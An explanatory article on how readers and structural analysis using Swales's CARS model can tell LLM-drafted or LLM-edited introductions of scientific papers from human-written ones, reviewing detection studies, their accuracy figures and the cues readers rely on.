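# Telling introductions of scientific papers drafted by large language models from human-written ones

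## What an introduction does and how an LLM can be involved in writing it

In the introduction, the opening section of a research paper, authors explain what they studied, which earlier work they build on and why the study was worth doing. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, authors have been able to use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text on request, to do some or all of this writing. Some ask an LLM for a whole introduction, while others write their own and ask it to smooth the English. Reviewers and editors sometimes want to know which happened, but they usually have only the finished text to judge from.

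### What the section is for

The standard account of introductions comes from the linguist John Swales. In *Academic Writing for Graduate Students*, a textbook written with Christine Feak, he compares researchers to plants competing for light and space. Researchers compete for acceptance by their peers and for readers, who, unlike a teacher marking a term paper, can stop whenever they like. For this reason few authors, probably under 10% by Swales's estimate, open by announcing their own study. Most first try to persuade the reader that the topic matters and that work on it remains to be done.

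The story an introduction tells can differ a good deal from what happened. The textbook includes a small study by Swales and Feak of where writers place connectors such as "however". The study's introduction presents it as a natural response to a gap in the literature. It leaves out that the study began in 1992, when a student asked Swales whether there were rules for placing connectors and he had no answer ready.

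A writer can draft an introduction without having taken part in the research, because it needs only the literature, which is mostly public, and a statement of aim, which fits in a sentence. Methods and results sections consist of facts that only the people who did the work have. In *ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections* (2023), Sikander, Baker and colleagues gave the LLM GPT-4 only the aims of 18 published medical studies. They asked it for background, research gap and aim, then for a more detailed background, and experienced researchers rated the results about as publishable as the originals. The chemist Heather Desaire, who builds programs for detecting LLM text, said in Scientific American's *‘ChatGPT Detector’ Catches AI-Generated Papers with Unprecedented Accuracy* that her team worked on introductions because ChatGPT can write them fairly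 easily if it has the background literature.

People who build introduction-writing systems make the same assumption. Garg, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing*, gave LLMs a paper's title, its abstract and the titles, abstracts and author lists of related papers, and called these inputs "minimal yet sufficient". *LECTOR* (2026), a paper about one such system, defines the task as *I* = *F*(*G*, *C*), where *I* is the introduction, *F* is the LLM, *G* is a graph of the reasoning steps that lead to the paper's central idea, and *C* is the list of works to cite, with no term for the experiments.

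This skips one part of the work, choosing what to cite. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) gave their LLMs the works that the original authors had cited, and they acknowledge that human authors make this selection themselves as part of the writing. The models also had less information about those works than the original authors did, with abstracts for about 72% of them and only titles and author names for the rest.

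Garg and colleagues found that introductions averaged 597 words and 13.4 citations in 800 papers from NAACL 2025, a conference on language processing, and 771 words and 15.3 citations in 3,100 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Introductions in the 76 applied linguistics papers that Sadallah and colleagues used averaged 615 words and about 14 cited works. Individual papers vary a lot (the conference papers range from 1 to 58 citations), so an unusual length or few citations is weak evidence that an LLM drafted an introduction.

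### The CARS model: three moves and ten steps

Swales called the usual pattern "Create a Research Space", or CARS. It divides an introduction into three moves, where a move is a stretch of text with one function in the argument. The author establishes a territory (Move 1), establishes a niche in it (Move 2) and then occupies the niche (Move 3). Each move consists of smaller units called steps. The table lists the ten steps that Sadallah and colleagues use, with example sentences for an imaginary paper on planted roofs.

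| Move | Step | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establishing a territory | Claiming centrality | Overheated homes have become a central concern for city planners. |
| | Topic generalization | Top-floor flats usually stay warmer at night than flats near the ground. |
| | Reviewing previous research | Measurements in Lyon found that planted roofs cooled the rooms below by two degrees. |
| 2. Establishing a niche | Indicating a gap | However, those measurements covered only recent buildings. |
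| | Question raising | Would a planted roof cool an old, badly insulated building as much? |
| | Continuing a tradition | The Lyon measurements are worth extending to older buildings. |
| 3. Occupying the niche | Outlining purpose | Our aim is to find out whether planted roofs cool buildings from before 1950. |
| | Announcing present research | We recorded bedroom temperatures in 40 such buildings over two summers. |
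| | Announcing principal findings | Rooms under planted roofs were 1.5 degrees cooler on the hottest nights. |
| | Indicating structure | Section 2 describes the buildings and Section 3 gives the results. |

Swales' own list, which the UMass teaching handout *creating research space* reproduces, has an eleventh step, counter-claiming, which belongs to Move 2 and means directly attacking an earlier claim. Sadallah and colleagues dropped it because the experts who labelled their human-written introductions never used that label.

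Moves are easier to recognise than steps. In the same study, two graduate students labelled 32 introductions between them, and their labels matched the experts' for 91% of sentences by move but only 75% by step. They had the most trouble with the step "Continuing a tradition". A reader applying the scheme by hand should probably trust a judgement that Move 2 is missing more than a judgement about which kind of Move 2 is present.

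Authors don't always follow the scheme. The textbook treats reviewing earlier research, establishing a niche and stating the purpose as obligatory and the other steps as optional, but 28% of the 76 human-written introductions omit a whole move, which LLMs seldom do. Authors also return to earlier moves, most often to review more literature.

Stock phrasing is much older than LLMs. Swales and Feak give students skeleton openings to fill in, such as "Recently, there has been growing interest in", and quote a 1984 aerospace paper that starts with "The increasing interest in". A formulaic first sentence may only reflect how the author was taught to write.

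### From a title to a grammar check

An LLM can enter the writing at several points, which differ in how much the author hands over.

An introduction is LLM-drafted when an LLM wrote it with no human wording to start from. The least an author can supply is a title. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, took 30 articles from two healthcare simulation journals and asked GPT-4o to write a 500-word introduction for each title. With only a title, the LLM has to come up with the background, the gap and the aim, and it can only guess what the study did. An abstract gives it the real aim and the main result, but no literature. Sadallah and colleagues gave the LLM the paper's sources and the full paper without its introduction, which is most of what the author had.

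Cheng and colleagues also tested a borderline case. Two of the researchers reduced each paragraph of the original introductions to three or four bullet points, and GPT-4o turned the points back into prose. The result is closest to LLM-drafted text because the LLM wrote all the sentences, although a person supplied the ideas and their order rather than just a title.

An introduction is LLM-edited when a person wrote it first and an LLM then rewrote, improved or corrected it. Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024), in *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, had ChatGPT edit heavily, giving it complete introductions and asking for new ones written from them. They also tried milder requests to "improve" the text and to edit its grammar. Cheng and colleagues used a heavy edit, covering grammar, sentence structure and overall readability, and a light one, covering only spelling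 and punctuation.

Researchers probably use LLMs more often to edit their own text than to generate whole passages. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern. Miletić and Falk also asked colleagues and students which prompts they used, and the answers ranged from "Improve the following" to requests about coherence, tone or grammar.

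An LLM can also write the first version, which the author then revises by hand. This human-edited draft may end up with the same mixture of human and LLM wording as an LLM-edited text, but the plan of the argument came from the LLM. One introduction can contain several of these kinds of text. Miletić and Falk note that real documents tend to alternate between passages that a person wrote alone and passages that an LLM improved.

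The question "Was this written by AI?" therefore raises a different concern in each case. If an LLM drafted the introduction from a title, the concern is whether anyone who knows the study chose the claims and read the sources. If it worked from the full paper, the facts about the study are the author's, but it is unclear who decided which gap mattered and how the earlier work fits together. If it rewrote existing text, the concern is whose sentences they are. If it only checked the grammar, it did what a human copy editor might have done, and readers learn almost nothing about the research from a "yes". If a human edited the LLM's draft, the answer is already "yes", and it is more useful to ask how carefully the author checked what the LLM wrote.

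Cheng and colleagues broadly regard light editing by an LLM as the sounder practice, heavy editing as a grey area, and writing from bullet points or a title as suspect. Journal policy can be stricter. Desaire and colleagues report that editors were quick to require full disclosure of AI-edited text as well as AI-generated text, so an author could break a journal's rules by not disclosing a use that few people would object to.

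The evidence worth looking for should also depend on how the LLM was involved. A light edit leaves the author's argument and citations in place, so only the wording could reveal it. If the LLM drafted the introduction from a title, the wording, argument and citations might all show signs of it. This is an inference from how the texts are produced, but it explains why a check that works well on LLM-drafted introductions can fail on LLM-edited ones.

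### How researchers test whether anyone can tell

To test whether readers or software can recognise LLM text, researchers need examples whose origin they know. The usual method is a paired design, in which they take a published introduction, have an LLM write or edit a version for the same paper, and compare the two. Because both versions concern the same study, differences between them can't come from the topic. Researchers often remove other giveaways too. Sadallah and colleagues gave each LLM the length of the original as a target, Sikander and colleagues matched font and text size, and Desaire and colleagues deleted all citations so that their program could not learn from them. Each step makes the comparison cleaner but less like the situation of an editor, who sees the citations and can check them.

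An editor also sees only one version of an introduction. Sikander and colleagues gave their assessors both introductions for each paper. Sadallah and colleagues kept the two versions at least 20 items apart, so their reader had to judge each one separately, which is much closer to ordinary reviewing.

The simplest way to ensure that the human-written introduction in each pair was written by a human is to use one from before ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues did this with articles from 2000 to 2022, and Desaire and colleagues with introductions from 2022. Other studies are less certain to have human-written text. Sikander and colleagues used the 18 latest comparative studies in one journal for a paper published in November 2023, so some of the human authors may have had help from ChatGPT. Sadallah and colleagues do not give the years of their original introductions.

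The LLM may have seen old papers in training. Garg and colleagues chose papers from 2025 for this reason, though they concede that they cannot entirely rule out overlap. Their study measured how well LLMs write introductions, not whether anyone can spot them. Sadallah and colleagues told the models not to try to recall the original. It is hard to find text that is certainly human-written and certainly new to the LLM, and for detection studies it matters more that the text is human-written.

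Two numbers describe how well a reader or a detector (a program that scores how likely a text is to come from an LLM) distinguishes LLM texts from human-written ones. The detection rate is the share of LLM texts correctly identified, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts wrongly attributed to an LLM. In a blind test by Sadallah and colleagues, one student judged 60 LLM-drafted introductions and 60 originals, using the CARS guidelines and a summary of how LLM introductions tend to differ. The student identified 54 of the LLM-drafted introductions, a detection rate of 90%, and mistook 6 of the originals for LLM writing, a false positive rate of 10%. Both rates are needed to judge a reader, because one who attributed all 120 introductions to an LLM would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

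A detector that wrongly flags fewer human texts usually misses more LLM ones. Desaire and colleagues deliberately accepted more misses to reduce false positives. On 5,000 introductions from 2022, 500 from each of ten journals, their program's false positive rate was about 1%, so it still wrongly flagged around 50 of them.

Both rates assume a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't fit LLM-edited text well. Cheng and colleagues let their raters choose among five answers, from wholly human to wholly AI. Of the 30 introductions that people had written unaided, the raters called 5 wholly human, 13 wholly AI, and 12 something in between. Excluding those 12 gives a false positive rate of 13/18, or 72%. Counting them as correct gives 43%, and counting them as errors gives 83%. The right figure depends on whether calling an unaided text "lightly edited by AI" is a mistake.

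## How well readers do without guidance

Most reviewers and editors have not been taught to recognise LLM text, so they judge a suspicious introduction by their general experience of reading papers. Few studies have tested such readers on introductions. Most have used abstracts, and some have used student papers or journalism.

### GPT-4 against published medical introductions

Sikander and colleagues ran the fullest trial on introductions, comparing 18 published in the medical journal *eClinicalMedicine* with versions GPT-4 wrote from the study aim alone. The eight assessors were medical doctors with a PhD and at least four papers as first author. Each read six or seven pairs without knowing which text was which, and three assessors judged each pair, for a total of 54 assessments.

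Assessors correctly identified the GPT-4 text in 24 of the 54 assessments (44%). They could also answer that they couldn't tell, so this doesn't mean they did worse than chance. The other 30 assessments were split almost evenly between that answer and a wrong guess. When assessors did guess, they were right about 24 times in 39, or about 60%, which is hard to distinguish from luck with so few guesses.

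Readers preferred GPT-4's introduction in 32 assessments (59%) and the published one in 18 (33%), and had no preference in the remaining four. Half of those who chose GPT-4's version praised its flow and formulation. The 24 who guessed correctly split evenly between the two versions, so recognising the LLM's text didn't put them off it.

The median score for content was 9 on a ten-point scale for both sets, but the assessors' complaints differed. They called GPT-4's content too superficial 13 times and the human content once. They called the human content too detailed 21 times and GPT-4's nine times. These faults roughly cancel out in an average, but an editor who wants to know whether the authors have read the literature would probably mind superficiality much more.

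GPT-4's introductions also scored half a point higher for readability, but they were harder to read according to two standard formulas, Lix and Flesch-Kincaid. Both formulas are based on the length of words and sentences, and a higher score means a harder text. GPT-4's introductions had a median of 72 on Lix and 20 on Flesch-Kincaid, compared with 62 and 18 for the human-written ones. Sikander and colleagues suggest that the formulas don't measure flow. That seems right, since an introduction full of long words can still feel easy to read if each sentence leads smoothly into the next.

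The paper's title calls GPT-4 and human researchers "equal" at this task, but the data don't support so strong a word. The researchers decided in advance to ignore differences of up to one point, and calculated how many pairs they needed by assuming that scores would vary little (a standard deviation of 1), but scores for the human introductions ran from 1 to 10. The assessors also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.06 for publishability, −0.01 for readability and 0.08 for content. If three experienced researchers score the same text almost independently of each other, their scores contain little information about the text, and a comparison will tend to find no difference even if the texts differ. Sikander and colleagues argue that having three assessors per pair makes up for this, but averaging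 scores only helps if the assessors' judgements have something in common.

Two features of the design also made GPT-4's task easier. The researchers removed the references, the easiest part of an introduction to check, from the published introductions because GPT-4 didn't supply any by default. They chose assessors who had used ChatGPT little or not at all. The result describes how newcomers in 2023 judged introductions without citations, whereas a reviewer today usually has citations to check and more experience with language models.

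More recent readers did no better, however. The five raters in the study by Cheng and colleagues, all healthcare simulation researchers, were right in 19% of their 150 judgements. Choosing at random among the five answers would give 20%. They did worst on the title-only drafts, getting three of 30 right.

The raters called 13 of the unaided human introductions wholly AI and five wholly human. They called three of the title-only AI drafts wholly AI and ten wholly human. They seem to have noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they took polish as a sign of a competent human writer, though 60 judgements by five people can't establish that. Free detectors separated the same texts much better.

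### Whether knowing the subject helps

Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, gave 13 board-certified neurologists three pairs of texts. One text in each pair came from a published paper, and ChatGPT wrote the other from the subject and keywords. For each pair, the neurologists first read only the two abstracts and picked the one they thought ChatGPT had written. They then read the introductions and reference lists and decided again.

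| Topic of the paper | Assumed familiarity | Right from the abstracts | Right after the introductions and references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs that detect the COVID-19 virus by scent | Low | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Staining of a cannabinoid receptor | Moderate | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Markers for a form of meningitis in dogs | High | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The specialists did best on the topic they knew best, but the evidence that familiarity helped is only one paper and three extra correct answers, and they did no better on the moderately familiar topic than on the least familiar one. The gain from the extra material is more convincing because it appears in all three pairs.

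The cause of the gain is less clear. Readers saw each introduction with its reference list, and ChatGPT's references were invented. It at one point declined to supply any, then produced 15 when the researchers asked for "fictitious" ones. One specialist who picked the right text gave "generic references" as the only reason, because surnames like Davis, Johnson and Smith looked random. Another drew on knowledge of the field, objecting to an opening sentence that presented a rare complication as typical of the disease: "I don't think a neurologist would write this sentence". The researchers did not allow the internet or books, so an editor who can search for the references has an advantage that these specialists lacked.

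Other studies disagree about whether subject knowledge helps. Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, gave 35 academics pairs of term papers in German, one by a medical student and one by ChatGPT. They chose correctly in 48 of 69 rounds (70%, where guessing would give 50%). Physicians were right 72% of the time and humanities scholars 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and readers did no better on topics closer to their own field. In a 2023 study of abstracts, professors of orthopaedics did no better than trainees. But Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found a moderate correlation (0.35) between self-reported expertise and accuracy among 1,054 people judging news articles, although the group as a whole couldn't tell LLM text from human text.

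Subject knowledge may have helped the academics in the German study so little because they mostly didn't use it. Of the 187 reasons they gave for their choices, only three concerned errors of content. Nearly all the rest were about style and organisation, which a literary scholar can judge as well as a neurologist. Expertise probably helps when readers use it to check particular claims, but adds little to a general impression of the prose.

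### Why the early results on abstracts vary so much

In the first year after ChatGPT's release, researchers who tested readers on abstracts reported accuracies from about 30% to 93%. LLMs have changed since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the spread still apply to any claim that people can or can't spot LLM text.

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, had ChatGPT write abstracts for 50 medical papers from each paper's title and journal name. Four members of the research team then read a mixture of real and generated abstracts, one at a time. They caught 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged seven of the 50 originals (14%). They knew that some of the abstracts were generated, and the researchers concede that a reader without that warning might not have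 recognised the generated ones.

The 93% comes from *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023). Eight experts, each with at least 16 years of research experience, judged abstracts of 30 basic research papers and were right in 224 of 240 cases. They had read the full papers first, so they could check whether an abstract represented the work properly, and ChatGPT's often didn't. They gave ChatGPT's abstracts an average of 4.7 out of 10 for quality and the originals 8.1.

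Format also affected accuracy. The experts correctly classified all the abstracts without headings, 96% of those with three headings, and 84% of those with four. Without headings to follow, ChatGPT wrote too much about conclusions and too little about results. Those abstracts averaged 143 words, against 208 for the originals, so readers could have identified many of them by length alone. Introductions rarely have prescribed headings, so an LLM can get the proportions wrong in the same way, but few reviewers will have a reliable version to compare with.

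The orthopaedic readers in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers* (Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues, 2023) scored at the bottom of the range. Three trainees correctly classified 35% of the abstracts and three professors 32%, when random guessing would average 50%. Six people guessing at random would very rarely do so badly overall. Like the simulation researchers who judged introductions, these readers probably relied on cues that suggested the wrong answer. A seventh reader, a doctor from another specialty with an interest in statistics, got 16 of 21 right.

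These panels had only four, eight and seven readers, so one unusual reader can change the result. The LLM's instructions also differed. An LLM given only a title has to invent the study, while one given the full paper has real findings to report.

### Practised readers and newer models

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify AI-generated text, images or voices. Average accuracy was 58% across the seven studies that used academic writing or personal statements for applications. In one of them, 20 experienced surgeons read full-length manuscripts and were right 54% of the time. In another, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course correctly judged 97% and 99% of personal statements. Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable, which fairly describes the average. However, the review calculates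 its margins of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so a study with two excellent readers could hardly count as evidence that anyone beats chance.

The best evidence that some people are very good at spotting LLM text without guidance comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers tested readers on articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, and on LLM versions with the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who didn't use LLMs for writing caught 57% of the LLM articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used LLMs for work such as editing and copywriting caught 93% and wrongly flagged under 5%, with no training or feedback. The researchers had found one of these five by accident, then looked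 for four more with a similar background, and all four did well. The majority verdict of the five was wrong on one of 300 articles, half written by humans and half by three LLMs.

The five readers were less reliable individually. One of them, who had identified every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the researchers told o1-pro to avoid common signs of AI writing. That reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Skill at detecting one LLM's writing may not carry over to a newer model.

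It is also uncertain whether this skill carries over to introductions, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers. Their practised readers relied partly on stilted quotations and a lack of humour or surprise, which are of little use in judging a medical introduction. The unpractised readers tended to attribute any neutral tone to an LLM, which would lead them to misjudge most human-written papers.

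Using LLMs does not by itself teach people to recognize their writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 33 people with machine learning experience to say whether abstracts were human-written, LLM-edited or LLM-drafted. All of them had used LLMs and most reported a good understanding of them, yet only 35 of their 98 answers were right, about what guessing among three options would give. Of the 33 LLM-drafted abstracts, they identified three and called 20 human-written, even though the LLM was a small one, Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed that LLM help was common but seldom believed that an LLM had written the whole text. Their task was harder than the magazine readers', with shorter texts and a third possible answer, but the contrast still suggests that people learn to recognize LLM prose by working on it regularly.

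The newest test, *Confidence without consensus?* by Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), used models from that year. Eight urologists read 60 abstracts for 15 studies. Each study had its published abstract and one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had worked from the full text of the paper. The urologists recognised 49% of the LLM abstracts and wrongly flagged 38% of the human ones. They flagged 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts, 51% of Gemini's and 40% of Claude's, so they flagged Claude's about as often as the human ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts may have been easier to spot because they contained about twice as many numbers as the human ones.

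The urologists' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were right 61% of the time when they chose the highest confidence rating, and 50% of the time when they chose the next one down, which was their most common choice. They also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (kappa = −0.01). Pooling opinions worked for the five practised magazine readers because each had some skill and they noticed different things. Pooling would do little for eight people whose verdicts are close to random, so an editor can't make up for unreliable reviewers by adding more of them.

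Seven of the eight urologists were still in training, and the researchers did not test experienced LLM users separately. It is unknown whether such users could recognise an introduction written by a 2026 model.

### The reasons readers give

Several of these researchers asked readers to explain their guesses. The same few reasons recur, and most have both helped and misled people.

| Reason for suspecting an LLM | Where it helped | Where it misled or made no difference |
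|---|---|---|
| Superficial or vague content | 15 of 24 correct guessers gave it in the trial by Sikander and colleagues (introductions) | It was a main reason for the urologists of Hack and colleagues, who caught only half of the LLM abstracts |
| Formal language, textbook structure | The other 9 correct guessers gave it in the same trial | A neutral tone led unpractised readers to flag human articles for Russell and colleagues |
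| Repetition, lack of a common thread | No clear case | It drove suspicion in the study by Doru and colleagues but did not reliably predict a correct answer |
| Generic-looking references | One specialist chose correctly on this alone for Abani and colleagues | The same specialist found references outside their own research hard to assess |
| Faultless statistics | The best reader of Makiev and colleagues used it | Only that one reader tried it |
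| Missing results or numbers | One reader for Akpinar and colleagues correctly took numbers as a human sign | Another flagged a human abstract because it gave no results |
| Complicated or unidiomatic English | No clear case | Readers in the same study flagged human abstracts for it |
| Particular overused words | Practised readers relied on them for Russell and colleagues | Vocabulary came up in 31% of those readers' explanations for false positives |

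Sikander and colleagues list reasons only for the assessors who guessed right, which makes those reasons weaker evidence than they seem. Those who guessed wrong may have complained just as often that the human-written text was superficial. The separate count of complaints about content is more useful, because every assessor who gave less than full marks for content had to say what was wrong. Flagging only the introductions that assessors called too superficial would have caught 13 of the 54 readings of GPT-4's text (24%) and wrongly flagged one of the 54 readings of a published introduction (2%). At least for an LLM that had only the aim to work from, superficiality therefore seems to be a useful clue when present, though it is often absent. The clue should be weaker for an LLM that has the full paper and its sources, because it has much more to say.

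The quality of the English is the least safe basis for judging whether an LLM wrote a text. Some of the veterinary specialists thought that ChatGPT wrote better English than the published authors, and one thought a human abstract was the "more robotic" of a pair. One machine learning reader guessed that a human-written abstract was by a non-native speaker, then decided that an LLM might have written it. A reviewer who reasons like this will tend to accuse authors who write in a second language.

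Vocabulary helps people who know which words to look for. The inexperienced readers of magazine articles suspected any fancy or unusual word, while the experienced ones knew the specific words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Even they made mistakes when a human author used one of these words.

The remark about "generic textbook introduction structure" is the vaguest in the list, because human authors also learn a pattern from textbooks. A reader can make it more precise by looking at which moves an introduction contains and in what order. The student who caught 90% of the LLM-drafted introductions in Sadallah and colleagues' study had learned to do this.

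## Checking the structure of the argument

A reader can check the structure of an introduction by noting what each sentence does for the argument, regardless of its wording, and looking at which steps of the CARS model appear and in what order. Most of the evidence that this method works comes from Sadallah and colleagues.

### 76 papers and 608 generated introductions

The human-written introductions come from 76 published articles in applied linguistics, the study of how people learn and use languages. Other researchers had collected 80 articles, 20 from each quarter of a ranking of journals by prestige, and experts had already labelled the steps in the articles' introductions. Sadallah and colleagues dropped four that were behind paywalls.

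Four LLMs then wrote new introductions for the same papers: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two models that researchers can run on their own machines, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model wrote every introduction twice, once with each of two prompts. The basic prompt was just a request for an introduction. The CARS-guided prompt also included definitions of the moves and steps and an instruction to plan the sequence of moves before writing. This produced eight sets of 76 introductions, one for each combination of model and prompt, or 608 in total.

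Labelling all of these by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-5.5. They gave it the experts' manual and three worked examples. For each introduction, it had to cut the text into segments, decide the move and then the step for each segment, and write a one-sentence reason before each label. The researchers settled on this procedure after trying others. The LLM found too few segments when asked only to mark where they began (6.6 per introduction on average, against the experts' 9.6), and too many when it labelled each sentence separately.

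The researchers compared the LLM's labels with the experts' on the 32 introductions that the two graduate students had also labelled. The LLM agreed with the experts on the move in 90% of sentences and on the step in 69%, against 91% and 75% for the students. It was as good as the students at recognising a gap and almost as good at recognising a review of earlier research, but much worse at recognising a claim that the topic is important. Its F1 score on that step, which combines how many cases a labeller finds with how many of its labels are correct, was 0.46, against 0.70 for the students. This matters because one of the main findings is that LLMs open with such claims too often.

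Sadallah and colleagues argue that using one labeller for both kinds of text removes the labeller as a source of difference. That is true only if the labeller, GPT-5.5, makes the same mistakes on both, and they checked it only on human-written text. GPT-5.5 also labelled its own introductions, along with those of the other three models.

### Where human and LLM introductions differ

The table gives the main comparisons. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest value among the eight LLM sets, and a segment is a stretch of text that carries out one step.

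| Feature | Human-written | LLM-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Opens by claiming that the topic is important | 46% | 58–84% |
| Opens with earlier research | 32% | 0–12% |
| Average number of moves used, out of 3 | 2.67 | 2.93–3.00 |
| Average number of steps used, out of 10 | 5.3 | 6.1–7.4 |
| Share of segments that establish a niche (Move 2) | 16% | 15–27% |
| Average number of segments | 9.4 | 9.9–13.9 |
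| Returns at least once to an earlier move | 66% | 50–95% |
| Different move sequences among 76 introductions | 36 | 8–35 |

The opening is the easiest feature to check. Nearly half of the human authors began by claiming that their topic was important, so an editor can conclude very little from such a first sentence. Opening with earlier research is better evidence of a human author, because it was at least 2.7 times as common among the originals as in any LLM set. The LLM labeller was also good at recognising this step. None of the 608 generated introductions opened with the present study (Move 3). Some human authors do, but Swales estimates that they are fewer than 10%, so this sign will seldom be available.

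The other large difference is that human authors more often leave out parts of the scheme. The author never established a niche in 19 of the originals, stated no explicit gap in 32, and never claimed that the topic was important in 10. The models added the missing element in 86–96% of the generated counterparts. The averages for the basic prompt imply that at most 3–7% of those introductions omitted a move, compared with 28% of the originals. An introduction that goes straight from the background to the study without stating the gap is therefore some evidence that a person planned it.

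The strength of that evidence depends on the journal. Human authors in the most prestigious quarter of journals used 2.88 moves on average, so at most one in eight of them left a move out. In the third quarter, the average was 2.50. The generated introductions averaged 2.97 to 2.99 in every quarter. Many human-written introductions in leading journals therefore cover all three moves, so doing so is only weak evidence there that a model wrote the text.

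In seven of the eight sets, the models also devoted a larger share of segments to the niche (Move 2) than the originals did. The exception was GPT-5.5 with the basic prompt, which devoted 70% of its segments to the territory and mentioned gaps less often than the human authors did. Treating repeated mentions of gaps as the mark of an LLM would therefore miss many of the introductions GPT-5.5 wrote with that prompt. The models also changed function more often. In seven sets, the average segment was 50 to 57 words long, compared with 65 in the originals.

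Each model used certain sequences of steps especially often. With the basic prompt, 57% of GPT-5.5's introductions contained a claim of importance, followed directly by a generalization and then a review of research. The most common three-step sequence among the human authors was review, generalization, review, which appeared in only a quarter of their papers.

Whether an introduction goes through the three moves in order is not a useful sign of LLM authorship. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemma returned to an earlier move in 67–74% of introductions, about as often as human authors, and Qwen did so in 95%. The kind of return does differ. In the generated sets, 89% of returns went from the niche back to the territory, compared with 57% of human returns. The models usually did this to review more literature before restating the gap. Human authors also went back to the literature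 after announcing their own study, which the models seldom did.

The number of different move sequences separates most of the sets from the originals, but an editor with one submission sees only one sequence and so can't measure variety. The measure is unreliable even for a whole collection, since Qwen with the basic prompt produced 35 different sequences and the human authors produced 36.

### Measuring how alike two introductions are

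The counts above describe whole sets. To compare individual introductions, Sadallah and colleagues treated each one as a sequence of labels and calculated an edit similarity. The starting point is the edit distance, the smallest number of labels that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity:

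edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

Suppose a human author reviews earlier research, generalizes about the topic, reviews more research and outlines the paper's purpose. An LLM's version of the same introduction claims that the topic is important, generalizes about it, reviews earlier research, points out a gap in that research and outlines the paper's purpose.

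- Human: RR, MTG, RR, OP
- LLM: CC, MTG, RR, Gap, OP

Replacing the first RR with CC and inserting Gap before OP turns the first sequence into the second, so the distance is 2. The longer sequence has five labels, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

A second measure, bag similarity, compares the share of words in each class between the two introductions, regardless of order. It is the sum, over all classes, of the smaller of the two shares. If the human author gives 70% of the words to Move 1 and 30% to Move 3, and the LLM gives 50%, 20% and 30% to Moves 1, 2 and 3, the bag similarity is 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8.

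Compared with the original introductions to the same papers, the generated ones had a bag similarity of 0.75 to 0.83 for moves, but an edit similarity of only 0.38 to 0.43 for steps. The models gave each move roughly the right amount of space but arranged the steps quite differently from the author. Pairs of human-written introductions to different papers had an average edit similarity of 0.33, so an LLM given a paper's content seems to match the author's sequence of steps only a little better than another author's introduction to an unrelated paper does.

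Within a set, the generated introductions were more alike (0.37 to 0.46) than the human ones (0.33). The lowest LLM figure, again from Qwen with the basic prompt, is only slightly above the human one.

### Why the CARS definitions made the models more rigid

All four models wrote more uniform introductions with the CARS-guided prompt, although it explicitly allowed moves to recur and to appear in any order. In the blind test, 63% of Claude's CARS-guided introductions went straight through Moves 1, 2 and 3, compared with 13% of its basic ones and 15% of the originals. Across the full corpus, every model's guided introductions returned to earlier moves less often than its basic ones, and the number of different sequences fell, from 24 to 11 for Claude and from 35 to 25 for Qwen.

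Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the models follow the order in which the prompt presents the moves, whatever the prompt says about order. They point to earlier work in which LLMs drifted toward the standard order when analysing moves rather than writing them. The numbers are also consistent with a second explanation, that a model given a list of ten steps may treat it as a list of things to include. For every model, the guided introductions used more steps than the basic ones, up to an average of 7.4 for Gemma.

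The measurement may exaggerate the effect, because the definitions in the prompt come from the same manual that GPT-5.5 used to label the results. This may have made the guided introductions easier to divide into clean steps. But if LLMs tend to favor the standard order when they label text, GPT-5.5 may have made the human introductions look more regular than they are, which would hide part of the difference.

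A few of the 76 papers are themselves about Swales's model or similar analyses, so the people who wrote them know the scheme. An expert examined four of these papers, and none of their introductions followed the standard order. Two had no explicit niche, and one returned to the territory after announcing the study and ended there.

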